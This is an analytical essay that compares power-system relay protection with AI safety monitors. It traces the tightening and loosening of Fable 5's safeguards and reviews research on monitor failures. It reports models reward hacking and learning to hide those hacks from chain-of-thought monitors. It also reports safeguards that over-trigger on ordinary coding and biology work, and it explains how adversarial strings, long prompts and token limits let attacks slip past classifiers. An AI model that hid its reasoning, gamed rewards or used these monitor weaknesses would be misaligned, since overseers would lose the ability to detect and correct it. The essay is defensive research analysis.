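Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak extends an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however easy it is to use. A government could use an agreed scale of this kind to distinguish a breach of the safety margin alone from a breach of what the margin protects.

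The suspension lasted 19 days. It hurt security because, as Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, the same tools help both defenders and attackers.

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that users swore the returned model was less intelligent. Within a day, an outside tester showed that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

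### Loosening the safeguards

The first large reduction in blocks came on August 7. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and teach biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

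Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. The 85% figure is probably the August reduction reported again, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that it has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

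Anthropic changed the cybersecurity rule for Fable 5.1, which may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often a step in an attack. The system card describes the new model's safety margin as "wider" because the model is more capable, apparently in comparison with Opus 5, whose safeguards trip less often. It also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true if the new rule permits work that the old one blocked, or if the classifier has become better at recognising harmless work.

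Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, also gives an unusually direct measure of how much spurious trips reduce performance. Citing Anthropic's own table, paddo reports that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards tripped on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects made up nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity.

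If these reductions can be multiplied, biology blocks have fallen to about 9% of their level at launch. For the users in Axios' report, cybersecurity blocks have fallen to about 16% of their earlier level. These figures are rough because the comparisons cover different products and groups of users.

### Looser rules, higher thresholds or better classifiers

The number of blocks can fall because the developer permits more, raises the threshold for blocking, or improves the classifier's ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It can also fall because the people who trip the classifier most often have moved to another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that the company had recently expanded the programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for Mythos.

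The number of blocks alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose 1,000 biology fallbacks include one dangerous request. An 85% reduction leaves 150, and the published figure is the same whether or not the dangerous request is among them. Only a miss rate measured on the same test before and after the change would show whether the monitor now misses more dangerous requests.

| Date | Change | Effect on blocks | Evidence about misses |
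|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with a very wide margin | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of bug bounty |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding flagged, no figure | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked |
| August 7 | New biology rules, retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A check that it "would still generally trigger", no rate |
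| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with searches of source code permitted | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users | Full marks on a test of harmful requests, plus attacks by testers |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are as robust, no rate reported by Pogorelec |

The July classifier was better at recognising one technique, but as a result users got more false positives. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to detection in general. In August, Anthropic changed the rule and the classifier together. It said that the boundary had moved to let more through and that the classifier had become better at "discerning subtle differences". How much each change contributed to the 85% is unclear.

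The best evidence of a better classifier comes from September. Anthropic took a sample of cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did. The two models were about equally robust against an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the model and backtrack whenever a safeguard stopped it. A better classifier would produce fewer false positives at similar robustness, although the new rule could account for part of the difference.

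Fable 5.1's classifiers also flagged essentially every example in Anthropic's test of harmful requests. A score this high can rule out a large loss of protection, but not a small one on harder cases. The outside tests were harder. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker that tried to extract useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. It succeeded on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones, though with only 100 harmful queries, the true success rate on them could still be about 3%.

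Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits for known vulnerabilities. It never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone, but four sessions ended in a working exploit when testers also used a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own. These tests are far more informative than a count of blocks, but they don't give an overall miss rate because real attackers may behave differently from testers.

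### Whether the launch margin was too wide

Anthropic defends the wide launch margin by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that refining the biology classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Programmers gained from the early launch, and biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 were no worse off than during a delay, since that was already Anthropic's next most capable model. The argument is weaker for developers who used Fable 5 through its API, which refused flagged requests unless they had enabled fallback.

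Even people who admired the model thought its safeguards tripped too easily. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy" for launch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback as sometimes "comically" broad. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the restrictions would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If dangerous users move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's safety margin no longer protects against them.

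The August update partly supports both sides. It arrived about two months after launch, so the delay that Anthropic wanted to avoid was real. But if the new classifier catches dangerous requests about as well as the old one did, most of the biology that Anthropic blocked in June was blocked only because the classifier was unfinished. The hard cases are in professional research, not ordinary health questions, and Fable 5 was still of little use for that research in August. On those cases, the critics' better argument is that Anthropic should have arranged access for verified biologists sooner.

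### The relay engineers' cycle

Protection engineers know this sequence of tightening and loosening well. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) describes how a utility typically makes a relay more sensitive after it fails to trip. Several years may pass without incident before the line trips unnecessarily. The engineers are then inclined to undo the earlier change, which restarts the cycle.

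Their example of an unnecessary trip comes from Massachusetts, where the utility National Grid used a scheme in which the relay at each end of a line trips only if it receives a permission signal from the other end. A relay at a weakly supplied end may not detect a fault on the line, so the scheme lets it echo the other relay's signal back as permission, unless it detects a fault behind it. The echo adds dependability. In January 2008, lightning caused a fault on a neighbouring line. The relay at one end should have detected the fault behind it, but the current it used to determine direction was just below the level it needed, so nothing blocked the echo. One end of a healthy 345-kilovolt line tripped. National Grid turned off the echo on that line, and then on seven more.

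Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards followed a similar course in months instead of years. A reported bypass led Anthropic to adopt a more sensitive classifier, and it later loosened the safeguards after complaints about spurious trips. The biology safeguards don't fit this pattern, because Anthropic initially blocked almost everything and has reported no miss there that prompted a change.

The pressures on an AI developer are also more lopsided. Any one power line rarely trips unnecessarily, but an AI service's unnecessary trips annoy users every day, while known failures to trip are occasional shocks. A developer that responds to whatever it hears about will tend to loosen its safeguards steadily until the next shock. Published miss rates would show this loosening.

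Pond and colleagues argue that engineers can escape the cycle by giving the relay more information. For example, instead of turning off the echo, they can have the relay send it only if the voltage has also dropped. Requiring the two ends to agree works on the same principle. Engineers traditionally set each relay to reach 120% to 150% of the line's electrical length to be sure of covering the whole line. Information from the second relay keeps this extra reach from causing many unnecessary trips.

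For an AI service, the most useful extra information is often who is asking. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which the text of a request can't reliably show. Its verification programmes supply some of that information, so verified users can have a narrower margin while everyone else keeps the wide one. However, an attacker who steals a verified account, or gets one by deception, also faces only the narrower margin.

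## Saturation: why relays misread the largest faults

Thresholds and safety margins work only if a monitor's reading rises with the danger. During the largest faults, a relay's current transformer can saturate, meaning its output stops following the line current. The relay may then miss a fault on the equipment it protects, or trip for a fault somewhere else.

### How a current transformer works

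A current transformer is an iron ring around the line's conductor, with a wire wound many times around the ring. Alternating current in the line produces an alternating magnetic flux in the iron, and the changing flux induces a voltage in the winding. That voltage drives a small current through the relay. If the transformer's ratio is 2000 to 5, a line current of 2,000 amperes should send 5 amperes to the relay.

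The relay and the wires leading to it form the burden, measured in ohms. A larger burden needs a higher voltage to carry the same current. Voltage depends on how fast the flux changes, so the flux at any moment depends on the voltage accumulated over time.

An iron core can carry only a limited amount of flux. Hargrave, Thompson and Heilman (2017), in *Beyond the Knee Point*, describe the core as a fixed number of tiny magnets that line up with the field. Once they have all lined up, the flux cannot rise any further, so the voltage collapses and the relay's current drops to almost nothing, although the line current is still flowing. The core recovers when the line current reverses, but it may saturate again within the next half-cycle. The relay then receives a short burst of current in each half-cycle and little in between.

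Engineers find a core's limit by applying a voltage to the winding and recording the current that magnetises the core. In service, this current never reaches the relay. Plotted against the current, the voltage rises steeply, starts to bend at the "knee" and then flattens. In one of Hargrave and colleagues' examples, magnetising the core takes 0.01 of about 15 amperes at 60 volts, but 10 of 134 amperes at 496 volts. The knee in this example is at 200 volts. By convention, saturation begins where the error in the current reaching the relay passes 10%, typically at about twice the knee voltage.

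### Offset and leftover magnetism

A current can saturate the core by being too large, but a smaller one can also do it if it is lopsided. Current in a power line cannot change instantly, so a fault that starts at an unfavourable point in the voltage cycle shifts the whole current wave to one side of zero. This shift, called the direct-current offset, fades over several cycles. While it lasts, each half-cycle on one side adds more flux than the following half-cycle removes.

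The offset decays with a time constant τ = (X/R) / (2πf), where X/R is the ratio of reactance to resistance in the circuit feeding the fault and f is the grid frequency. Flux follows the accumulated current, so a full offset eventually contributes an amount proportional to τ. The alternating part contributes a peak proportional to 1/(2πf), which is smaller by a factor of X/R. The core must therefore be able to carry 1 + X/R times the flux of a fault without offset.

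This is the worst case, but *Determining CT Requirements for Generator and Transformer Protective Relays* (Chowdhury, Finney and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that 95% of faults start within 40 degrees of the voltage maximum, where the offset is smaller.

The core may also be partly magnetised before the fault begins, because some flux, called remanence, stays in the iron after a breaker interrupts an earlier fault. Remanence hastens saturation if the next fault pushes the flux in the same direction and delays it if the push is the other way. In a survey of 141 current transformers on a 230-kilovolt system, 43% held more than 40% of their maximum flux. When remanence is 80% of the maximum, only a fifth of the core's capacity is left in that direction, so the core would have to be five times as large to compensate.

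Engineers disagree about how much remanence matters. Hargrave and colleagues usually leave it out of the sizing calculation, because the extra saturation lasts only about half a cycle and allowing for it often requires an impractically large transformer. Chowdhury and colleagues say that relays that decide in less than a cycle must generally allow for remanence.

### The sizing test

Engineers can check for saturation with a test based on guidance from IEEE, the engineering standards body. In the form given by Mooney (2007), in *Distance Element Performance Under Conditions of CT Saturation*, a current transformer avoids saturation if

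(1 + X/R) × (fault current / rated current) × (burden / standard burden) ≤ 20.

The 20 comes from the transformer's rating. With its standard burden and no offset, it must deliver 20 times its rated current with an error of at most 10%.

Take a fault of 20 times the rated current, an X/R of 12, and a burden of 1 ohm against a standard 4 ohms. The result is

(1 + 12) × 20 × (1/4) = 65,

so the transformer saturates if the offset is at its worst. Without the offset, the figure would be only 5. The same transformer has four times the capacity it needs for a symmetrical fault, and less than a third of what it needs for a fully offset one.

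Hargrave and colleagues use a stricter version that adds the winding's own resistance to both burdens. With half an ohm of winding resistance, the result in this example rises from 65 to about 87. They also stress that a result above 20 means only that the transformer could saturate, because most faults have less than the full offset.

Saturation takes time, which the IEEE guide estimates as

T = −τ × ln(1 − (K − 1) / (X/R)),

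where K is the core's capacity divided by what a symmetrical fault requires. Here K is 20/5 = 4 and τ is about 32 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid, so saturation begins after about 9 milliseconds, or just over half a cycle. Until then the relay has an accurate reading, which several of the remedies below rely on.

### Too little current: the missed fault

An overcurrent relay trips when the current exceeds a setting, so a saturated transformer can make it trip late or not at all. *CT Saturation in Industrial Applications*, a paper by Kasztenny, Mazereeuw and Jones from the manufacturer GE, describes an extreme case. A small motor is fed from switchgear that can deliver 64,000 amperes into a fault, but the current transformer on the motor's circuit is rated for only 50 amperes. During such a fault, only brief spikes of current reach the relay, some lasting a millisecond or two. The root-mean-square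 value of that current, the usual measure of its strength, can fall to 1–2% of what it should be.

The relay's electronics lose more of the signal. Its converter clips the tops of the spikes, and a relay that takes 8 to 16 samples per cycle may take only two or three of them near the cycle's peaks. Relays that extract only the 60-hertz part of the signal can read a tenth of what relays that measure its total strength do.

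Kasztenny and colleagues worked out the highest setting at which one relay would still trip on time:

| Fault current | Multiple of the transformer's rating | Highest workable setting, as a multiple of rated current |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 A | 20 | 8 |
| 10,000 A | 200 | 15 |
| 50,000 A | 1,000 | 14 |

The reading falls slightly between the last two rows. With a setting of 14.5, this relay would trip on time at 10,000 amperes but might not at 50,000. Testing it only at moderate currents would not reveal the problem.

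In practice, GE's relays have some margin. Kasztenny and colleagues found that one of its motor relays would trip on time at 64,000 amperes with any setting up to about 17, while a typical setting is about 12. They explain that engineers choose a small current transformer when the load is small, and a small load also calls for a low trip setting, which even a tiny fraction of a very large fault current can exceed.

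Saturation can also make distance relays miss faults. These relays use the ratio of voltage to current to estimate the distance to a fault, so a current reading that is too low makes the fault appear farther away. Mooney simulated a fault at the far end of a line, with the relay set to cover 125% of the line's length and a burden six times the limit from the sizing test. The relay detected the fault within a cycle, but as the transformer saturated, the apparent distance grew until the fault seemed to lie outside the range the relay covered.

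### A false difference: the needless trip

A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. When a fault occurs elsewhere, the same current passes through the equipment and the two readings should cancel. If one current transformer saturates before the other, the readings differ, and the relay may treat the difference as current flowing into an internal fault.

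The danger is greatest at a busbar, the set of conductors where several circuits meet. According to a GE Vernova text on relaying, the current transformer on the faulted circuit carries the total current supplied by all the other circuits, so it may saturate badly while their transformers remain accurate. If the relay trips, it disconnects every circuit on a healthy busbar.

Hargrave and colleagues describe a needless trip in March 2017 at a power transformer connecting 138-kilovolt and 69-kilovolt systems. A fault outside the protected zone produced a large offset, which saturated the current transformers, and the relay tripped. After about seven cycles the offset had gone and the readings matched again.

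Another of their cases involved no fault. Technicians were testing backup generators connected to a power transformer. When the power transformer was energised, it drew a one-sided surge called inrush current, which passed through the current transformers on both sides of a generator. These had identical ratings, but the wires to the relay were 15 feet long on one side and 300 feet on the other, giving burdens of 0.17 and 2.44 ohms. The current transformers on the side with the longer wires saturated first, and the relay tripped the generator.

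Saturation is much less likely to make a differential relay miss an internal fault. In *CT Saturation Tolerance for 87L Applications*, Xu, Proctor and colleagues analysed a line fed from both ends. During an internal fault, both currents flow towards the fault and add together, so even a badly distorted reading from one end rarely prevents a trip. Saturation mainly threatens security in differential relays and dependability in overcurrent relays.

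### Larger transformers and percentage restraint

The most direct remedy is a larger current transformer, but this is often impractical. Near a generator, the X/R ratio can be so high that the core would need more than 50 times the capacity required for a symmetrical fault. Industrial switchgear often has no room for larger cores.

Doubling the turns ratio is cheaper where the transformer has a suitable connection. It halves the current sent to the relay and doubles the voltage available to drive it, which brings the result in the worked example down from 65 to about 16. However, the current is halved at all times, so small faults are harder to detect. Another option is a core with a tiny air gap, which retains less than 10% of its flux. With a larger gap, the transformer can't reproduce the offset well, and some relays use the offset as a warning of saturation.

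Differential relays can instead tolerate some error through percentage restraint. With currents counted as positive when they flow into the protected equipment, the relay calculates

operating current = |I₁ + I₂|

restraining current = |I₁| + |I₂|

and trips only if the operating current exceeds a minimum value and

operating current > slope × restraining current.

Suppose 10 units of current pass through to a fault elsewhere, but a saturated transformer measures only 6 units leaving. If we ignore the timing shift that saturation also causes, the operating current is 4 units and the restraining current is 16. The ratio is 25%, so a relay with a 30% slope does not trip. If the transformer measures only 4 units, the ratio is 43% and the relay trips needlessly.

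Raising the slope would also prevent that trip, but the relay would miss more small internal faults. If 10 units enter and a fault diverts one, the ratio is 1/19, or about 5%, and the relay doesn't trip. Many relays therefore use a low slope for small currents and a higher one for large currents, such as 30% and 60% in one of Xu and colleagues' examples.

Even the higher slope fails if the saturated transformer produces no output, because the operating and restraining currents are then both 10. Their ratio is 100%, the same as for an internal fault fed from one end. No useful slope can distinguish the two cases, so the relay needs other information.

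### Using the time before saturation

A fast relay can reach its decision while the reading is still accurate. Mooney tested a distance relay that ran a high-speed calculation alongside a conventional one. For a nearby fault, the high-speed calculation tripped the relay more than half a cycle earlier. But when the transformer saturated very early in the first half-cycle, it took nearly one and a half cycles. Fast decisions are also less steady and leave the relay more exposed to remanence.

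A differential relay can use the same interval to identify a fault elsewhere. When such a fault begins, the restraining current jumps at once, but the operating current stays low until a transformer saturates. During an internal fault, both rise together. In the design that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, the detector checks for a jump in restraining current of more than 1.25 times rated current, with less than half that change in operating current. If this condition lasts about 2.5 milliseconds, the relay switches to a higher slope.

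With this logic, a core with 1.8 times the capacity required for a symmetrical fault was enough in their tests, whereas the IEEE sizing test requires more than 50 times. The transformer in the worked example has 4 times the symmetrical-fault capacity, so it would pass with this logic despite failing the IEEE test badly. But Chowdhury and colleagues' allowance for remanence triples the requirement to 5.4 times, which the transformer does not meet.

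The higher slope makes the relay less sensitive for as long as it applies, perhaps a second. Kasztenny and Samineni (2024), in *Transformer Differential Protection Revisited*, note that the detector does not block the relay, which can still trip if the outside fault causes an internal one. But the internal fault has to produce a larger difference than it normally would to trip the relay, so a small one could go undetected until the relay returns to its normal slope.

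### A separate element for very large currents

Inrush current enters a power transformer without leaving it, so a differential relay could mistake it for an internal fault. Many relays recognise inrush by its second harmonic, a component at twice the grid frequency, and block the trip. Saturated current transformers produce harmonics too. Thompson and Kasztenny (2018) point out in *New Inrush Stability Algorithm Improves Transformer Protection* that a heavy internal fault can therefore block the relay meant to clear it.

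One solution is a separate unrestrained element, which trips whenever the operating current exceeds a very high threshold, whatever the harmonics or restraining current. The threshold has to be above the largest possible inrush current and, if the relay cannot detect outside faults, above the largest false difference they could cause. *Application of Settings*, part of a GE manual for a busbar relay, tells engineers to allow for saturation when setting this element even though the relay has a saturation detector.

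The unrestrained element improves dependability only for the heaviest internal faults. Lowering its threshold would cover more internal faults, but inrush or a fault elsewhere could then cause a needless trip because the element has no restraint to prevent it.

### Detecting an invalid measurement

A relay's ordinary processing can hide the evidence of saturation. Saturation gives the raw current a distinctive shape, with part of each half-cycle missing. The filter that extracts the 60-hertz component smooths over these gaps, so the result looks like a normal but smaller fault current. Hargrave and colleagues therefore advise engineers to examine the raw samples after a suspicious trip. In one case they cite, the error that caused a needless trip lasted only a quarter of a cycle.

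Some relays make this kind of check during operation. The line relay described by Xu and colleagues measures how far the current waveform departs from an ideal sine wave and adds the discrepancy to the restraining current. The difference between the currents at the two ends of the line must therefore be larger to trip the relay when the measurement is less certain. The relay gives the discrepancy up to five times as much weight when large currents at the two ends flow in a pattern typical of a fault outside the line.

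GE Multilin's *B30 Bus Differential System* manual describes separate states for normal operation, an external fault, and an external fault with saturation. After detecting possible saturation, the relay also checks the direction of the currents, since during an internal fault they should all flow towards the busbar. It returns to normal only after the operating current has stayed low for a set time. GE's *Theory of Operation* explains that the basic saturation test misses very fast saturation because calculating the current takes time, so the relay needs a second test.

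Overcurrent relays need the opposite response to saturation, because it makes their reading too low. Some detect heavy distortion and switch to a filter that estimates the current from its peaks, which helps them trip sooner. Any protective device needs a way to detect that its measurement is invalid and a rule for what to do then. This includes an AI monitor whose score may stop tracking danger on extreme inputs. Whether the rule should favour tripping or holding back depends on whether the invalid measurement is too low or too high.

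## How AI monitors fail on extreme inputs

An AI monitor's score, like a saturated current transformer's output, can stop tracking what it is meant to measure. This can happen when an input is unlike the training data, when an input is too long, when the monitor runs out of resources, or when training changes what the monitored model reveals. Researchers have measured at least one example of each, but most used constructed data, so their results show that these failures can occur, not how often they do in real services.

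### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier learns a boundary between harmless and harmful examples. Its confidence depends on how far an input lies from that boundary, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. In the simplest case, the classifier adds up the input's features, each multiplied by a learned weight, and converts the total z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

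If z = 2, the probability is 88%. A strange input with the same features at five times the strength has z = 10 and a probability of 99.995%, even if no training example resembled it. Neural networks compute their features in a more complicated way, but the last step is usually the same.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, deliberately produced such confident errors with an automated search. It searched for strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would make a classifier accept a harmful prompt when appended to it, and succeeded on 47 of 100 prompts. In 20 of 22 examples that Leong checked by hand, the classifier's danger score fell from at least 0.95 to at most 0.01.

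Unfamiliar inputs also cause spurious trips. The same classifier scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts in a collection of supposedly harmless traffic as unsafe. A change of language can also make a monitor miss more attacks. GPT-4o mini, a general language model that Leong used as a monitor, flagged 41 of 49 attacks in English but only 31 in Spanish.

Developers can easily overlook this weakness because they usually check a classifier on validation data held back from the same source as the training data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to judge whether an AI model's written reasoning was safe. One classifier's macro F1 score was 0.834 in validation and 0.448 in the test. Macro F1 gives equal weight to the safe and unsafe classes, and random guessing would score about 0.5 if both were equally common. The training examples were typically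 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and in one language, while the test examples averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. An input can therefore be extreme for a monitor because it is unusually short.

Condrey's explanation is that validation rewards a classifier for relying on clues that happen to be common in the training data. In a companion task, distinguishing AI-written solutions from human ones, a "Final Answer" marker typical of one model appeared in 93.6% of the training examples and none of the test examples. The marker is about as common in the validation data as in the training data, so validation cannot show that it will be missing from the test data.

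The fall in the safety score was measured, but this explanation of it is partly inferred from the companion task. Condrey also states that the classifier with the highest validation score did worst in the test, but in his own results two other methods did worse, scoring 0.362 and 0.350. Every method scored between 0.14 and 0.39 higher in validation than in the test, but the validation scores still gave some idea of which methods were better.

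### Inputs too long for the monitor

Google DeepMind has published the clearest measurements of a monitor failing as its input grows. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

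They then tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless prompts were ordinary coding requests padded with whole code repositories, and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, a short harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

A probe scores each token and has to combine these scores into one for the prompt. The simplest design averages them, which can hide harmful tokens in a long prompt. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 4.5, which clearly indicates danger. In a 900,000-token prompt with the same 100 harmful tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful tokens.

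An attention probe takes a weighted average of token scores, using learned weights. This helps only to a degree, because hundreds of thousands of small weights can still add up to more than a few large ones. Another design, MultiMax, replaces the average with the highest token score, or with the sum of several such maxima found with different learned weights.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design for further experiments. It takes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

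| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax, worst version | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

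The six monitors perform fairly similarly on short attacks, and a developer could not tell from that column that two of them are nearly useless on long ones.

The worst MultiMax probe instead trips on long harmless prompts, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless 500-token prompt would trip the probe 0.05% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens reduces this problem because one stray token can no longer trip the probe by itself. Two other versions of MultiMax flagged 8% and 44% of the long harmless prompts, so training details matter a great deal.

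Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on validation data that contained no long prompts. A threshold chosen on long prompts might have fixed some of the MultiMax probes. It could not have helped the plain average much, because its scores for long harmful and harmless prompts barely differ.

The selected design solves only the problem of length. It still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The paper recommends pairing probes with a language model that checks the cases where the probe's result is uncertain.

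A monitor can also fail on long inputs because its software cuts them off. Leong's test program accidentally passed only the first 1,000 characters of each text to the classifiers, and in 200 of 300 long examples the harmful passage came after that point. For those texts, the classifiers scored only harmless padding, so a "safe" score would have had no bearing on the harmful passage.

### Monitors that run out of resources

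Some monitors are reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before a visible answer. To control costs, developers often limit the number of tokens such a model can produce, including those used for hidden reasoning. If the reasoning uses all of them, the answer is empty.

Leong asked three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the danger of 100 prompts. None returned a valid score when limited to 16 tokens. With a limit of 500, each returned valid scores for 99 or 100 of the prompts and perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

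When a monitor returns an empty answer, many programs silently fill in a default score. Leong's program filled in 1.0, the most dangerous score, so harmless prompts appeared to be false positives. With the opposite default, the monitor would have let every attack through. Leong measured the failure to score but had no data on how many developers use such tight limits or defaults, so a deployed monitor that lets every attack through is still hypothetical.

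At intermediate token limits, the monitor returns fewer valid scores for attacks than for ordinary prompts. Half of o3's answers to simple harmless prompts were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but it needed 117 to reach the same rate on harmful prompts with adversarial strings attached. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curves give valid scores for over 99% of the harmless prompts but only about 15% of the attacks. A developer who tested only everyday prompts at that limit would conclude that the monitor worked. Leong measured this gap only on o3. The attacks were also longer and stranger than the harmless prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether harmfulness, length or strangeness used up the tokens.

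Human review can also run out of capacity, as a hypothetical example shows. If a team can review 500 flagged conversations a day and 2,000 arrive in one day, 1,500 are left over. A dangerous conversation at the back of the queue would wait three days. Once arrivals return to their usual 400 a day, the team would need 15 days to clear the backlog. An attacker could cause such a surge deliberately by sending many harmless requests that look suspicious. An automated monitor can also be overloaded and fail to reply in time. As with an empty answer, the system then needs a rule for handling cases without a score.

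### Training that changes the signal

Many transcript monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that GPT-4o could monitor a stronger reasoning model for "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut its developers did not intend. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

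The OpenAI researchers also tried penalising the model whenever the monitor found such a shortcut. They found that a little of this pressure made the model both more capable and better behaved. With enough pressure, though, models learn to write reasoning that hides their intentions, as Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The penalty applies only to shortcuts that the monitor can see, so a model can avoid it either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

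Google measured this effect in a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

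If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that caught every mentioned hack but no others would have recorded a 10% drop in hacking when hacking had risen 26%. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have made the trend look even better.

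In a comparable run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often after its reasoning was hidden from the training process. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, but the run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

Training changes a model in whatever way raises its reward, so a monitor can become less useful even while it works exactly as before. Relays do not have this problem, because a fault's current does not depend on how the relay responded to earlier faults.

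Developers can also apply this pressure without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. People disagree about whether it made the models' reasoning less revealing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doubts that these accidents are the main reason.

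Redwood suggests looking at 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of all inputs contained reasoning, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be about one in 4,000. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected episode. For such rare cases, Redwood also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a training example and checks whether the reward changes.

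### Detecting an invalid reading

Software can easily detect some invalid readings, such as when an answer is empty, when the software has cut off part of a text, or when a prompt is longer than any the developer tested the monitor on. Invalid readings are harder to detect when the monitor returns an ordinary-looking score.

One approach is to watch the scores as a group. Leong's test compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from the start of operation. For every possible score x, it calculates the share of scores at or below x in each set, and then takes the largest gap:

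D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|.

If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 50% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.4. An alarm sounds when D exceeds a threshold that Leong chose by running the test on harmless traffic.

Leong tested this on four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased prompts, mixed languages and adversarial strings. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 of the new kind. In 86.8% of 800 trials, the alarm sounded after the switch and did not sound on a matching stream without a switch. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The alarm eventually sounded in every trial, but the remaining 13.2% failed because it sounded before the switch or also sounded on the matching stream.

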